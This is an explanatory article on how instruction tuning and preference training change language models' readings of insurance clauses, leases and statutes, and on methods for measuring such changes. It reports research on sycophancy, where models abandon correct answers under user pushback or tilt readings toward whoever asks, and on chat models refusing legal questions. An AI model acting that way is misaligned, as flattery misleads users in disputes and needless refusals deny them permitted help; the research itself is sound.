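# How instruction tuning and preference training affect the way language models interpret rules

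## What are base and chat models, and what does it mean to interpret a rule?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini by training it further, first to follow instructions and then to give answers that people like. People now ask these chatbots about statutes, contracts and insurance policies. To answer, a chatbot has to interpret a rule, which means deciding what a written text requires in a situation that its words may not plainly cover. Developers meant the further training to make models helpful and pleasant to use, but it may also have changed how the models interpret rules and whom their interpretations favor.

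### From predicting text to answering questions

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training. The developer collects a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, many facts, and detailed patterns in which words appear together.

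A base model continues text. Given the line "Is a GPS unit a car accessory?", it may well produce a second question, because such lines often appear in lists of questions. It may also produce an answer, a forum reply or the rest of a shop's help page. Researchers who want a yes or no therefore write the prompt so that one of those words is the most likely continuation. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ended their questions with "Final answer is:" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

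Instruction tuning continues the same kind of training on different material. The developer collects example requests, each paired with a good answer, and trains the model to predict the answer from the request. Afterwards, the model is most likely to follow a question with an answer. Besides this format, the model learns other patterns in the example answers, such as their typical length, how much they hedge, and their cooperative reading of the request.

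In preference training, the model writes two or more answers to one request, and a person, or another model standing in for a person, picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores how much people would like a new answer, and then adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chat model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods usually rest on the same mathematical model of how people choose. They reinforce whatever people liked about the chosen answers, which could be a correct reading of the clause or just good news, and the choice alone does not record which it was.

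"Tuned model" is the general term for a model that has had instruction tuning, preference training or both. A model that its developer labels "Instruct" has often had both, so comparing it with its base version may not show which stage caused a difference. Purushothama and colleagues treat instruction tuning as the next general-purpose stage after pretraining, and list alignment to human preferences and training in step-by-step reasoning among the later additions.

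### One insurance clause, three readers

Steve's car insurance covers "Vehicle Damage", which the policy defines as loss or damage to his car or to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". He has a minor accident, and his GPS navigation unit, which is in the car at the time, breaks. Does the policy cover the unit?

In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) adapted the puzzle from the wording of consumer insurance materials. It is one of the 138 items that Purushothama and colleagues later put to language models.

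A literal reader checks each condition against the words of the clause. The navigation unit belongs to Steve, and it was in the car. It is also an accessory in the dictionary sense, because it is an extra thing that makes the car more useful. Nothing in the clause requires an accessory to be bolted down or sold with the vehicle, so the literal reader concludes that the policy pays.

Someone looking for the ordinary meaning asks instead how speakers of the language would understand "car accessories". The evidence includes what drivers call such things, what shops put on the accessories shelf, and what a survey would find. A navigation unit on the dashboard probably qualifies, but a phone running a map probably does not, although it helps the driver just as much and would pass the literal test.

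The purposive reader asks what the coverage is for. Presumably it compensates a driver for losses when something happens to the car, including loss of the equipment that travels with it, and the words in brackets keep the insurer from paying for a unit that somebody drops in the kitchen. Steve is paid under this reading too.

The three readers agree here, but a small change to the facts would make them differ. If the collision throws the unit out of an open window and it breaks on the road, the literal reader has trouble justifying payment, since the unit was neither in nor on the car when it was damaged. The purposive reader readily pays, because the coverage exists for this kind of loss. The ordinary-meaning reader has to decide whether people would describe the unit as damaged "while in the car", and might not know.

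Ordinary meaning carries particular weight in American courts. Textualists, who give a law's words priority over its makers' aims, treat it as the main question, but Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, argue that textualists' opponents need it too. They take the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule that says "No vehicles in the park" and ask whether it bans bicycles. They imagine a good survey of the residents bound by the rule, in which either 99% or 1% think a bicycle is a vehicle, but the page with the answer is missing. They suggest that no theory of interpretation would tell a judge not to bother finding that page. The thought experiment is persuasive, but it shows only that ordinary meaning counts for something, and leaves open how much it counts against a clear purpose.

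### Charity, leniency, purpose and favor

If a chatbot tells Steve that his policy pays, the answer could come from several tendencies. The model might be charitable toward the drafter, assuming they meant something sensible by the clause. It might be lenient toward the person the rule governs. It might follow the rule's purpose. Or it might give the user the answer that helps him. On the GPS item, all of these tendencies lead to the same answer, so the item is poorly suited to telling them apart.

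For example, a landlord's standard lease says that a tenant who wants to leave must give a month's notice "by signed letter". A tenant instead sends an email with her name typed at the bottom, and the landlord reads it the same day. The landlord, who wants another month's rent, asks a chatbot whether the notice counts.

Reading the clause by its purpose favors the tenant, because the clause exists so that the landlord knows in time to find somebody new, and he did know. Leniency toward the tenant, who is bound by the clause, gives the same result. Charity toward the drafter favors the landlord, because someone who asked for a signature presumably had a reason, such as proof of who sent the notice, and a typed name doesn't provide that proof. Favoring the user also counts against the notice, because the user is the landlord.

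If the tenant asks the question instead of the landlord, favoring the user leads to the opposite answer, but the other approaches lead to the same answers as before. If the landlord is still the user but the email goes to a junk folder he never opens, reading the rule by its purpose now favors him, because the email did not inform him in time. A lenient reading would still let the tenant leave, because she did her best.

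Charitable and purposive readings are the hardest pair to tell apart. A purposive reader could decide that the purpose of the clause was proof, and would then agree with the charitable reader. But the charitable reader starts from the drafter's choice of words and looks for a good reason for it, while the purposive reader starts from the clause's aim and will depart from the words if they conflict with it.

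### Two doctrines that favor one side

A favorable reading can still be correct, and in some disputes the law requires one. Waldon and colleagues describe two such doctrines. Under *contra proferentem*, the preferred reading of unclear contract terms is the one that favors the party that agreed to the contract but did not draft it. Under the rule of lenity, courts should read unclear criminal laws in favor of the defendant.

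One of their insurance items illustrates the first doctrine. Tom's home policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". A strong wind drives the waves of a nearby lake against his house, and the waves damage the roof. The damage is "from" wind if a cause may act through something else, but not if the wind has to do the damage itself. Both readings are reasonable and the insurer wrote the clause, so Tom should win. The doctrine depends on a person's role in the contract, so a chatbot applying it would have to say that the company pays even if the insurer's own claims handler asked. A chatbot that favored whoever was asking would side with the handler instead, but the two chatbots would give the same answer if only policyholders asked.

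Both doctrines apply only when a reader finds the text unclear, and people are bad at judging whether it is. Waldon and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people whether claims like Tom's were covered, and how many out of 100 others would agree with them. On the items written to be controversial, people overestimated the agreement by about 15 points on average. A reader who thinks everybody shares her view sees no ambiguity, so she doesn't apply either doctrine.

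Lay readers in the same study leaned toward saying that a claim succeeded. When the researchers expected a claim to succeed, 89% of answers matched their expectation, compared with only 72% when they expected it to fail. The readers may have sympathized with policyholders, or they may have preferred to answer "yes", which in this experiment always meant that the insurer pays. An earlier study by Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson varied what "yes" meant and found no such preference. Either way, if a model leans toward policyholders, some of that lean may come from the way people answer such questions and may be present before any preference training.

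An example for lenity is *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2024. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the federal sentencing guidelines increase the sentence if the robber "physically restrained" a victim. The appeals courts disagree about whether pointing a gun is enough. By one judge's count, at least five require more, while the Eleventh Circuit and four others do not. If lenity applies to sentencing guidelines, a reader who finds the phrase unclear should side with Deleon. Judge Robin Rosenbaum would have sided with him for a different reason. She thought the phrase was clear and that pointing a gun at someone without touching them does not physically restrain them. But precedent bound the court, so it upheld the longer sentence.

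### Who puts these questions to chatbots

A second judge on that panel, Kevin Newsom, agreed with Rosenbaum about the words and had also asked chatbots. He first did so in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided in May. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline in a client's yard, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, and wanted his insurer to handle the resulting injury claim. Coverage seemed to depend on whether the job was "landscaping", which the policy did not define. Newsom could not find one test in the dictionaries that settled whether landscaping had to be natural or had to be done for looks. He studied photographs of the trampoline, felt that it was not landscaping, and distrusted the feeling because he could not explain it.

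A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and afterwards whether installing an in-ground trampoline qualified. ChatGPT replied that it could. Google's Bard replied that this depended on how broadly one defined the term, and that there was no right or wrong answer. These replies did not affect the result. The court ruled against Snell because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no playground-equipment work, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. Newsom later decided that the general question about meaning was the better one, because models, like dictionaries, are best used to find out how people use a word, with the facts of the case left to the judge.

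In *Deleon* he was more systematic, asking GPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" ten times each, in a fresh chat every time. The wording varied, but all 30 answers involved bodily contact or a tangible object or barrier, which matched the reading he and Rosenbaum had reached by conventional methods. He concluded in the Eleventh Circuit opinion that language models could play a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and the other usual tools.

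Judge Newsom's main reason for trusting language models on ordinary meaning is their training data. In his Eleventh Circuit opinion in *Snell*, he pointed out that models learn from hundreds of billions of words, from novels and dissertations to comment threads, and so can predict how ordinary people use a word. That argument is about pretraining, but the chatbots he queried had also gone through instruction tuning and preference training. His argument still holds if those later stages don't change how a model interprets words. If they do, a chatbot's answer mixes ordinary usage with the preferences of the people who rated its answers, and no amount of pretraining text would remove that influence.

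At the same time, the legal scholars Arbel and Hoffman (2024) were making a broader case in *Generative Interpretation*. They propose using language models to predict, from a contract and outside evidence about it, what the parties would have said they meant. Their leading example is the litigation after Hurricane Katrina, in which tens of billions of dollars depended on whether a policy's exclusion for "flood" covered water from levees that had failed through negligence. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, and held that the word was unambiguous and covered any inundation. Arbel and Hoffman used ten models that turn phrases into lists of numbers, and measured how far the exclusion clause lay from phrases describing various kinds of damage. Man-made floods were about as close to the clause as natural ones, which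 supported the court's reading, and the method cost almost nothing. Arbel and Hoffman concede that a model cannot determine how close is close enough for a meaning to count as plain, and they leave that choice to judges. They also hope for a middle way between textualists, who want cheap and certain answers, and contextualists, who want courts to hear more evidence about what the parties intended.

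Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reran several of these demonstrations and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could reverse the result. They call this the reliability gap. Their second objection, the epistemic gap, is that a model's predictions need to match the judgments of the people whose language is at issue, and proponents have not shown that they do. This objection would apply even if every model gave the same answer every time. Similarly, a large survey asking breakfast-cereal customers about the temperature of the sun could be repeatable, but it would measure only what the customers believe. The effects of instruction and preference training are part of the epistemic gap, because a tuned model could consistently give a reading that it learned from its raters.

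Another difficulty is that a direct question invites a single answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses *Snell* to argue that asking a chatbot for the meaning of "landscaping" assumes that one correct meaning exists, and that most critics dispute only the further assumption that the model can supply it. This matters for *contra proferentem* and lenity because they apply when a text has two reasonable meanings, so Bard's noncommittal answer about the trampoline would have helped Snell's lawyer more than ChatGPT's yes.

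Newsom's questions mentioned no party, and he had no stake in the answer, whereas members of the public usually ask during a dispute. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026 for JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of that group (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Among 18-to-24-year-olds with a dispute, the share was 26%. Only 6% of users relied on the chatbot alone, and the typical user consulted between three and four sources.

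The survey measured use but not the quality of the answers. However, 77 people shared their conversations, which show the kinds of questions they asked. They usually asked about their own deposits, dismissals, refunds and evictions. They wanted letters drafted and lawyers' emails put into plain English, and some wanted comfort. One described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view of it. JUSTICE is concerned about such exchanges because training a chatbot to be friendly and validating seems to make it more prone to mistakes and more likely to reinforce a false belief.

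## How can a change in interpretation be measured?

Suppose a researcher describes the tenant's email to a base model and its chat version, and asks whether it counts as notice under the lease that requires notice "by signed letter". The base model continues with another question about leases, and the chat model replies that it cannot give legal advice. Neither has interpreted the clause, so comparing their outputs doesn't measure a change in interpretation. Even if the base model answered "no" and the chat model "yes", the chat model could have a general tendency to write "yes", or the formatting that the researcher put around one of the questions could have affected the answer. Researchers must rule out such causes before concluding that training changed how the model interprets the clause.

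### Missing answers and refusals

Two benchmarks from 2023 compared base and tuned models on legal tasks, and both show how missing answers complicate the comparison.

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) assembled 162 tasks, mostly on American law, and tested 20 models. Two of them, Incite-7B-Base and the instruction-tuned Incite-7B-Instruct, received the same prompts, which contained written instructions and up to eight solved examples. The average score on interpretation tasks, such as deciding whether an insurance policy covers a claim, was 46.6 for the base model and 54.5 for the instruction-tuned one. The average rose from 47.0 to 52.9 on tasks that asked for the legal outcome of a set of facts, but fell slightly, from 36.2 to 35.6, on tasks that involved recalling legal rules.

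These scores measure how often a model gave the expected answer, so they do not show how its interpretation changed. A model could gain eight points by accepting more good claims or by rejecting more bad ones. Some of the gain may also come from answering in the right format. Vicuna-7B, another tuned model, scored 3.9 on spotting legal issues, although most of those tasks are yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score about 50. Guha and colleagues attribute Vicuna's low scores to malformed outputs, such as blank spaces and random characters.

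Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) built LawBench, which has 20 tasks on Chinese law, and ran 51 models on it. They also recorded an abstention rate, the share of outputs from which they could not extract an answer because the model refused or ignored the requested format. Instruction tuning usually raised scores, even though the training examples were not about law. The LLaMA-2 chat models, which also had RLHF, sometimes refused more often and scored lower. Fei and colleagues concluded that adding RLHF can be counterproductive for legal tasks. But a score that counts a refusal as a wrong answer does not measure how the model would have read the law, though their conclusion may hold for a product that has to answer.

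Leaving out the refusals does not fully solve the problem. If the chat model refuses mainly when a clause is hard, the questions it does answer are easier, on average, than those the base model answered. A fair comparison uses only the questions that both models answered and includes a count of those dropped.

### Getting comparable answers from both models

For the insurance items, Purushothama and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. This method avoids the problem of missing answers from base models. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), it is appropriate for models that follow instructions poorly.

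This method always produces an answer, even when the model would have written something else. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that the most probable option letter often differed from the option in the written reply. On an opinion survey, the two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, which also refused up to 51.4% of the questions. For the 70B version, the disagreement could be as low as 13.3%.

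Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways that reading a model's answer from its first token can mislead. The model may be about to write a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", so its most likely first token is not an option. Or it may begin "A possible answer could be C", which the method records as choosing option A. They instead start the model's answer with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and read the probabilities of what comes next. This raised average accuracy on all eight tuned models they tested, by 1.8 to 25.9 points.

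With such a fixed opening, the first token can be a good guide to a short written answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base and tuned models general-knowledge questions ending in "Answer:" and let each model keep writing. The letter it wrote matched the most probable letter at least 98.5% of the time, except for two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. But a chatbot that explains a clause over three paragraphs may reach a different conclusion from the one its first token suggests. When a model reasons before answering, or its developer does not reveal probabilities, a researcher can instead ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers.

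Base models also respond better to a prompt that contains a few solved cases, because they can continue the pattern, but they may copy too much of it. Even tuned models can do this. When Wang and colleagues included a format example whose answer was "C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b-Chat, compared with 32.1% under a plain instruction to start with a letter. Similarly, if every solved contract case uses a literal reading, the model may read the next clause literally too. Both models therefore need the same examples, balanced across answers and approaches to interpretation.

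Chat formatting is harder to equalize. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, that uses special markers to label each message's role, such as user or assistant (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Base models have usually not learned this layout. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The template can affect results even when a model handles it without trouble. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding it to otherwise identical prompts lowered all six tested models' accuracy on a sample of mathematics questions.

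If a researcher tests the base model on plain text and the tuned model inside its chat template, training and formatting change together. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) separates their effects by running both models in both formats, which gives four results per question. A difference that remains when both models receive plain text probably comes from training, while one that appears only inside the template depends partly on the format. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends plain text for both models as the fairer comparison. That may be right, but people use chatbots with the template on, so a study that leaves it out could miss the interpretations users get.

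### A lean toward "yes" or "no"

Suppose a study asks only "Does the tenant's notice count?" If tuning made a model answer "yes" more often to any question, the model would seem to interpret the rule more favorably to tenants. People in surveys similarly tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five tuned models for the same tendency with 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The questions came from nine tasks, such as deciding whether a clause limits liability or whether a consumer term is void. Braun worded each question in five ways. The neutral wording offered two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". The other four asked for a yes or no: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", and two versions that replaced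 "Do you agree" with "Don't you agree" or "Do you disagree".

In English, all five models gave more negative answers with the plain yes-or-no wording than with the neutral wording, with increases from 31% to 203%. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" meant accepting the statement, but four of the five models still wrote "no" more often than they had chosen the negative label under the neutral wording. Braun concluded that the models lean toward the word "no" whatever it means. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

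The detailed counts make this conclusion doubtful. On 84 English questions about whether a clause stops a company from soliciting another's customers, every model chose "Restricted" every time under the neutral wording, although this was correct for only half of the questions. The yes-or-no wording raised accuracy from 50% to at least 94%, so most of the extra "no" answers there were corrections.

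The opposite wordings also allow a more direct test. A model that answers "no" to "Do you agree?" should answer "yes" to "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers across the two wordings should be "no". In Braun's English data, four of the models answered "no" only 35% to 40% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 51% of the time. If anything, most of the models leaned toward "yes" or mishandled the word "disagree". The study included no base models, so it cannot show whether tuning caused either problem.

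Asking a question and its opposite can separate a model's interpretation from a consistent bias toward "yes" or "no". The calculation uses the log-odds of "yes", ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model answers "yes". Log-odds are zero when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below it. Suppose the log-odds are 0.9 for "Does the notice count?" and 0.1 for "Does the notice fail to count?". Half the difference, 0.4, measures how strongly the model favors counting the notice. Half the sum, 0.5, measures its bias toward "yes".

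This works only if the lean is equally strong in both questions and the model understands the negation. Using several wordings is safer than using two. Purushothama and colleagues used nine for each insurance item, including reversed and negated ones.

### The party effect and the overall shift

Similar arithmetic can separate the effect of the user's side from a general change in reading. Call the two sides of a dispute A and B, and let L be the log-odds that the model gives to the reading that favors A. The researcher asks the same question twice, changing only which side the user is on. The party effect is half the difference between the results:

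Party effect = (L when the user is A − L when the user is B) ÷ 2

A positive party effect means the model's reading moves toward the side of whoever is asking. The average of the two values of L shows which side the model favors apart from this effect. The overall shift is the change in this average from the base model to the tuned one.

In the following invented example, the tenant is A, the landlord is B, and the reading that favors A is that the emailed notice counts.

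| Model | Probability of the tenant's reading when the tenant asks | Probability of the tenant's reading when the landlord asks | Party effect | Average L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.55 (L = 0.20) | 0.50 (L = 0.00) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tuned | 0.70 (L = 0.85) | 0.40 (L = −0.41) | 0.63 | 0.22 |

Training adds about 0.53 to the party effect. It also shifts the average by 0.12 toward the tenant, from 0.10 to 0.22. L rises by 0.65 for tenants, but most of that rise depends on the tenant being the one who asks. If the study had included only tenants, researchers might have concluded that training made the model lenient toward them.

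When the facts and the clause stay the same, a sound reading should not change with the party asking, so the party effect should be zero. This holds even under *contra proferentem*, which depends on who drafted the contract, not on who is asking. But the question has to be what the clause means, because good advice on how to argue a case will differ between the parties even if the model reads the clause the same way for both.

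The prompt also has to state who is asking, because a base model has no built-in idea of a user, and the tuned model should get the same statement. Mentioning an answer can also make it more likely. Yao and colleagues added sentences to their questions and measured how far each one moved the log-odds toward the option it named. "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of saying that a professor had chosen B. It is therefore sensible to name both parties and both readings in every version of the prompt, and to change only which party is asking.

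Measurement is also difficult because tuned models tend to give more extreme probabilities. Yao and colleagues measured the log-odds lead of a model's preferred answer over the runner-up, and found that post-training made it about two to twenty times larger. As a result, tuned models changed their answers less often when a user suggested a wrong one, even though the suggestion moved their log-odds at least as much. Counting only changed answers would have made the user appear to have less influence on tuned models.

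Log-odds can mislead in the opposite direction. If training multiplied all of a model's log-odds by the same number, the party effect would grow by that factor, even though the user's side mattered no more relative to everything else. In the invented example, multiplying the base model's log-odds by about 6.2 would produce a party effect of 0.63, the same as in the tuned model. But the probabilities would be 0.78 and 0.50 instead of 0.70 and 0.40, so multiplication alone does not explain these figures. Yao and colleagues offer a better check for real data. They sorted questions by how firmly each model held its answer and compared models at equal firmness. A study of contracts could do the same, using a version of each question that does not say who is asking.

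### Separating instruction tuning from preference training

A large party effect in a chat model would not reveal which stage of training produced it. LawBench, for example, cannot show that RLHF caused the LLaMA-2 chat models' refusals, because instruction tuning could have contributed.

Separating the effects of the two stages requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points during training. The change from the base model to the instruction-tuned checkpoint is the effect of instruction tuning, and the change from there to the next checkpoint is the effect of preference training. If the party effect in the invented example had been 0.20 after instruction tuning, preference training would account for 0.43 of the total increase of 0.53. If it had already been 0.60, preference training would have added only 0.03. The base model's result would be the same in both cases,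 and so would the final model's, so comparing only those two models would not show how much each stage contributed.

Some open model families include these intermediate checkpoints. Yao and colleagues used OLMo-2-7B, which is available as a base model, an instruction-tuned model (labeled SFT, for supervised fine-tuning), a model further trained with DPO, and a final released model. They also used Tülu-3-8B, which starts from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model and has checkpoints from the same three later stages. For Qwen2.5, Mistral, and Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1, they compared only the base and released models.

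Results from one model family may not hold in another. In one test, after a model had answered correctly, a simulated user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." In Tülu 3, the instruction-tuned checkpoint abandoned correct answers most often, and DPO reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the rate increased from instruction tuning to DPO and again in the released model. The effect of DPO therefore seems to depend on the data and the rest of the training recipe. The OLMo 2 results lack a comparison with the base model, which stopped answering with a letter once the user had replied.

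## How do readings change between base and instruction-tuned models?

Most comparisons of base and tuned models on legal work measure how often a model gets the expected answer. Purushothama and colleagues studied something closer to interpretation by recording which claims each of 15 models would accept in 138 insurance disputes. The models included six base models and a tuned counterpart of each. Tuning changed the number of accepted claims in five of the six pairs, sometimes drastically, but the number rose in some pairs and fell in others.

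### The insurance disputes

Steve's broken GPS unit and Tom's wave-damaged roof are two of the 138 items, which Waldon and colleagues wrote in 46 sets of three. Each set keeps the same clause and varies the story. The researchers expected most people to accept the claim in one version and reject it in another, and thought both answers were plausible in the third. In the version of Tom's story where they expected people to accept the claim, the wind damages his roof directly. In the version where they expected people to reject it, he is working on the roof in a gale, but the damage happens because his phone rings and he drops a heavy toolbox. A model that uses both the clause and the story should therefore accept some claims and reject others.

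About 30 people judged each item, and on 84 of the 138 a majority thought the policy paid. Their answers sometimes differed from what the researchers expected. In one set about escaping water, for example, people answered all three stories in much the same way. Purushothama and colleagues therefore compared the models with people's answers rather than with the expected ones.

Each prompt gave the clause and the story, then asked whether the policy covered the person, based only on how ordinary English speakers would understand a particular word, such as "accessory". The researchers added up the probabilities of "yes" in its various capitalizations, did the same for "no", and took the larger total as the model's answer. People in the survey answered a question that did not single out a word or mention ordinary speakers, and they could also choose "can't decide".

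### Which claims the models accepted

The table shows how many of the 138 claims each model accepted when the question ended with a plain "yes or no". The number in a Llama model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

| Model pair | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 28 | 59 | +31 |
| Llama-8B | 80 | 0 | −80 |
| Llama-3B | 127 | 53 | −74 |
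| Llama-1B | 138 | 138 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70 | 53 | −17 |
| Gemma-7b | 39 | 131 | +92 |
| Majority of people | 84 | 84 | |

After tuning, two of the six models accepted more claims, three accepted fewer, and one did not change. Overall, the base models accepted 58% of claims and the tuned models 52%. If tuning generally made models more generous to policyholders, the overall rate should have risen. The prompts did not say who was asking, so these figures are evidence about an overall shift, but not about whether a model's reading depends on which party asks.

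By Purushothama and colleagues' counts, the tuned Llama-70B accepted 59 claims, or 43%. This is about twice as many as the base model accepted, but the tuned model still rejected most claims. The counts contradict the paper's statement that tuning led the model to answer mostly "covered".

Some of these numbers probably have little to do with how the models read. Tuned Llama-8B rejected every claim, including those that almost everybody would pay, and Llama-1B accepted every claim both before and after tuning. Six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 items, and three of those six were base models, so tuning was not the only cause. The response bias described earlier could produce the same pattern, because a model that leans strongly enough toward "no" will reject Tom's claim whatever happened to his roof.

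The base models' counts are also fragile because the total probabilities for "yes" and "no" are close together, so a slight lean toward one word can reverse dozens of verdicts. Base Llama-8B, for example, gave its answers probabilities of only 0.14 to 0.37, with much of the remainder going to other words. Tuning widened the range of probabilities in all six pairs. For OLMo-2-7B, the range went from 0.19–0.56 to 0.00–0.99. Tuning therefore makes a model's answers much more decisive, even when the verdicts stay the same.

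### Whether tuning brought the models closer to people

A model could accept exactly 84 claims and still pick the wrong ones. To check for this, Purushothama and colleagues scored each answer as the probability of "covered" minus the probability of "not covered", which runs from −1 to 1. They then fitted a straight line that uses this score to predict the share of people who thought the claim succeeded. They measured the fit by R², the fraction of the variation in people's answers that the line accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the model's scores have no linear relation to people's answers.

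Tuning raised the best R² for most of the models. It rose from 0.25 to 0.52 for Llama-70B, from 0.04 to 0.20 for Llama-8B, from 0.07 to 0.18 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.03 to 0.06 for Llama-3B. It stayed at 0.01 for Llama-1B and fell from 0.10 to 0.06 for Gemma-7b. GPT-4, which has no base version in the study, reached 0.60. In an earlier abstract on the same question, Purushothama, Min, Waldon and Schneider (2025) described the gain from instruction tuning as slight, which fits the small models better than Llama-70B.

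Each figure is the best result from nine wordings of the question, and the best wording differs between models. Base Llama-70B did best on a multiple-choice version, while its tuned counterpart did best on the plain yes-or-no question. The tuned model still scored at least 0.27 higher on the yes-or-no question, since the base model scored no more than 0.25 on any wording. The base model is from Llama 3.1 and the tuned one is from Llama 3.3, so the comparison also includes any changes Meta made to its training between those releases.

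The Llama-8B pair shows why the fit and the count have to be read together. The base model accepted 80 claims, nearly the same number as people did, but its scores had almost no relation to which claims people accepted. The tuned model rejected every claim when asked for a yes or no, but its scores on a multiple-choice wording tracked people's answers better than the base model's did on any wording. Tuning apparently made the probabilities more informative but the plain answers useless, and someone who asked the chatbot about a policy would see only the answer.

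One way to judge an R² of 0.52 is to check how often each model's line predicts which side the majority of people took. With the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" set where the line crossed 50%, the prediction was right on 69% of items for base Llama-70B, 79% for the tuned version and 83% for GPT-4. Answering "covered" every time would be right on 61%, slightly better than tuned Llama-3B and tuned Gemma-7b. Setting the cut-off requires knowing what people answered, so a judge with a new clause could not count on the same accuracy.

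On the fitted line for tuned Llama-70B, a score of zero, where the model favors neither answer, corresponds to about 68% of people accepting the claim. The tuned model was therefore stricter with policyholders than ordinary readers were, even though tuning had made it accept more claims. GPT-4's line is flatter, so a substantial minority of people may disagree with even its most confident answers. The line predicts that about 30% of people would accept the claim when GPT-4 puts all its probability on "not covered", and that about 17% would reject it when GPT-4 puts all its probability on "covered".

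GPT-4 and the public disagreed widely on one item about an insurance claim. Belinda, a sculptor, fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her work in. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favored paying her, with a score of 0.85.

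The prompt asked GPT-4 to consider how people understand "internal source", and a bathtub in the house plainly is one. Whether paint counts as water is a question about a different word, so GPT-4's answer need not reflect a generous reading that covers paint because the accident resembles a burst pipe. The survey asked people a general question about the claim, which they could reject on any ground, including that paint is not water. Some of the apparent disagreement between models and people may therefore come from the difference in the question.

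With about 30 respondents per item, the measured share of people has a standard error of around nine percentage points when opinion is evenly divided, so even a perfect model of public opinion would have an R² below 1. The survey appeared in 2023, early enough that every model except GPT-2 may have been trained on it. Memorization of the published answers could have raised the largest models' scores, but it would be a weaker explanation for why a tuned model did better than its base version, which was probably trained on much the same text.

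### How often a new wording changed the answer

Purushothama and colleagues asked about each dispute in nine ways. Besides asking the plain question, they swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered, asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, and offered two options in either order. The facts and the clause stayed the same, so the verdict should have too.

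Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. These combinations all involved tuned models: five involved GPT-4, three Llama-8B and one Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral.

Some wordings would confuse people too. One asks whether the reader disagrees that John is not covered, so a reader who thinks he is covered has to answer "yes". Four of the nine wordings, including this one, accounted for 67% of the answers that went against a model's own majority, so the researchers repeated the count with only the other five. The table compares the two counts for the six pairs.

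| Model pair | Disputes with the same verdict on at least 7 of 9 wordings (base → tuned) | Disputes with the same verdict on all 5 remaining wordings (base → tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 37 → 80 | 95 → 21 |
| Llama-8B | 46 → 93 | 62 → 27 |
| Llama-3B | 3 → 15 | 14 → 33 |
| Llama-1B | 69 → 0 | 109 → 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27 → 30 | 41 → 25 |
| Gemma-7b | 36 → 98 | 43 → 82 |

Tuning made five of the six models more consistent when all nine wordings were counted, but four of the six less consistent when only the five remaining wordings were. The effect of tuning on consistency therefore depends on which wordings are used, and the study gives no reason to expect a general improvement.

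Tuned Llama-1B was probably repeating an answer without regard to the clause. "Yes" favors the policyholder in four of the seven yes-or-no wordings and the insurer in the other three. If a model always answers "yes", and always picks the same letter on the two multiple-choice versions, its verdicts split five to four on every dispute. Tuned Llama-1B's verdicts split that way on 129 of the 138 disputes.

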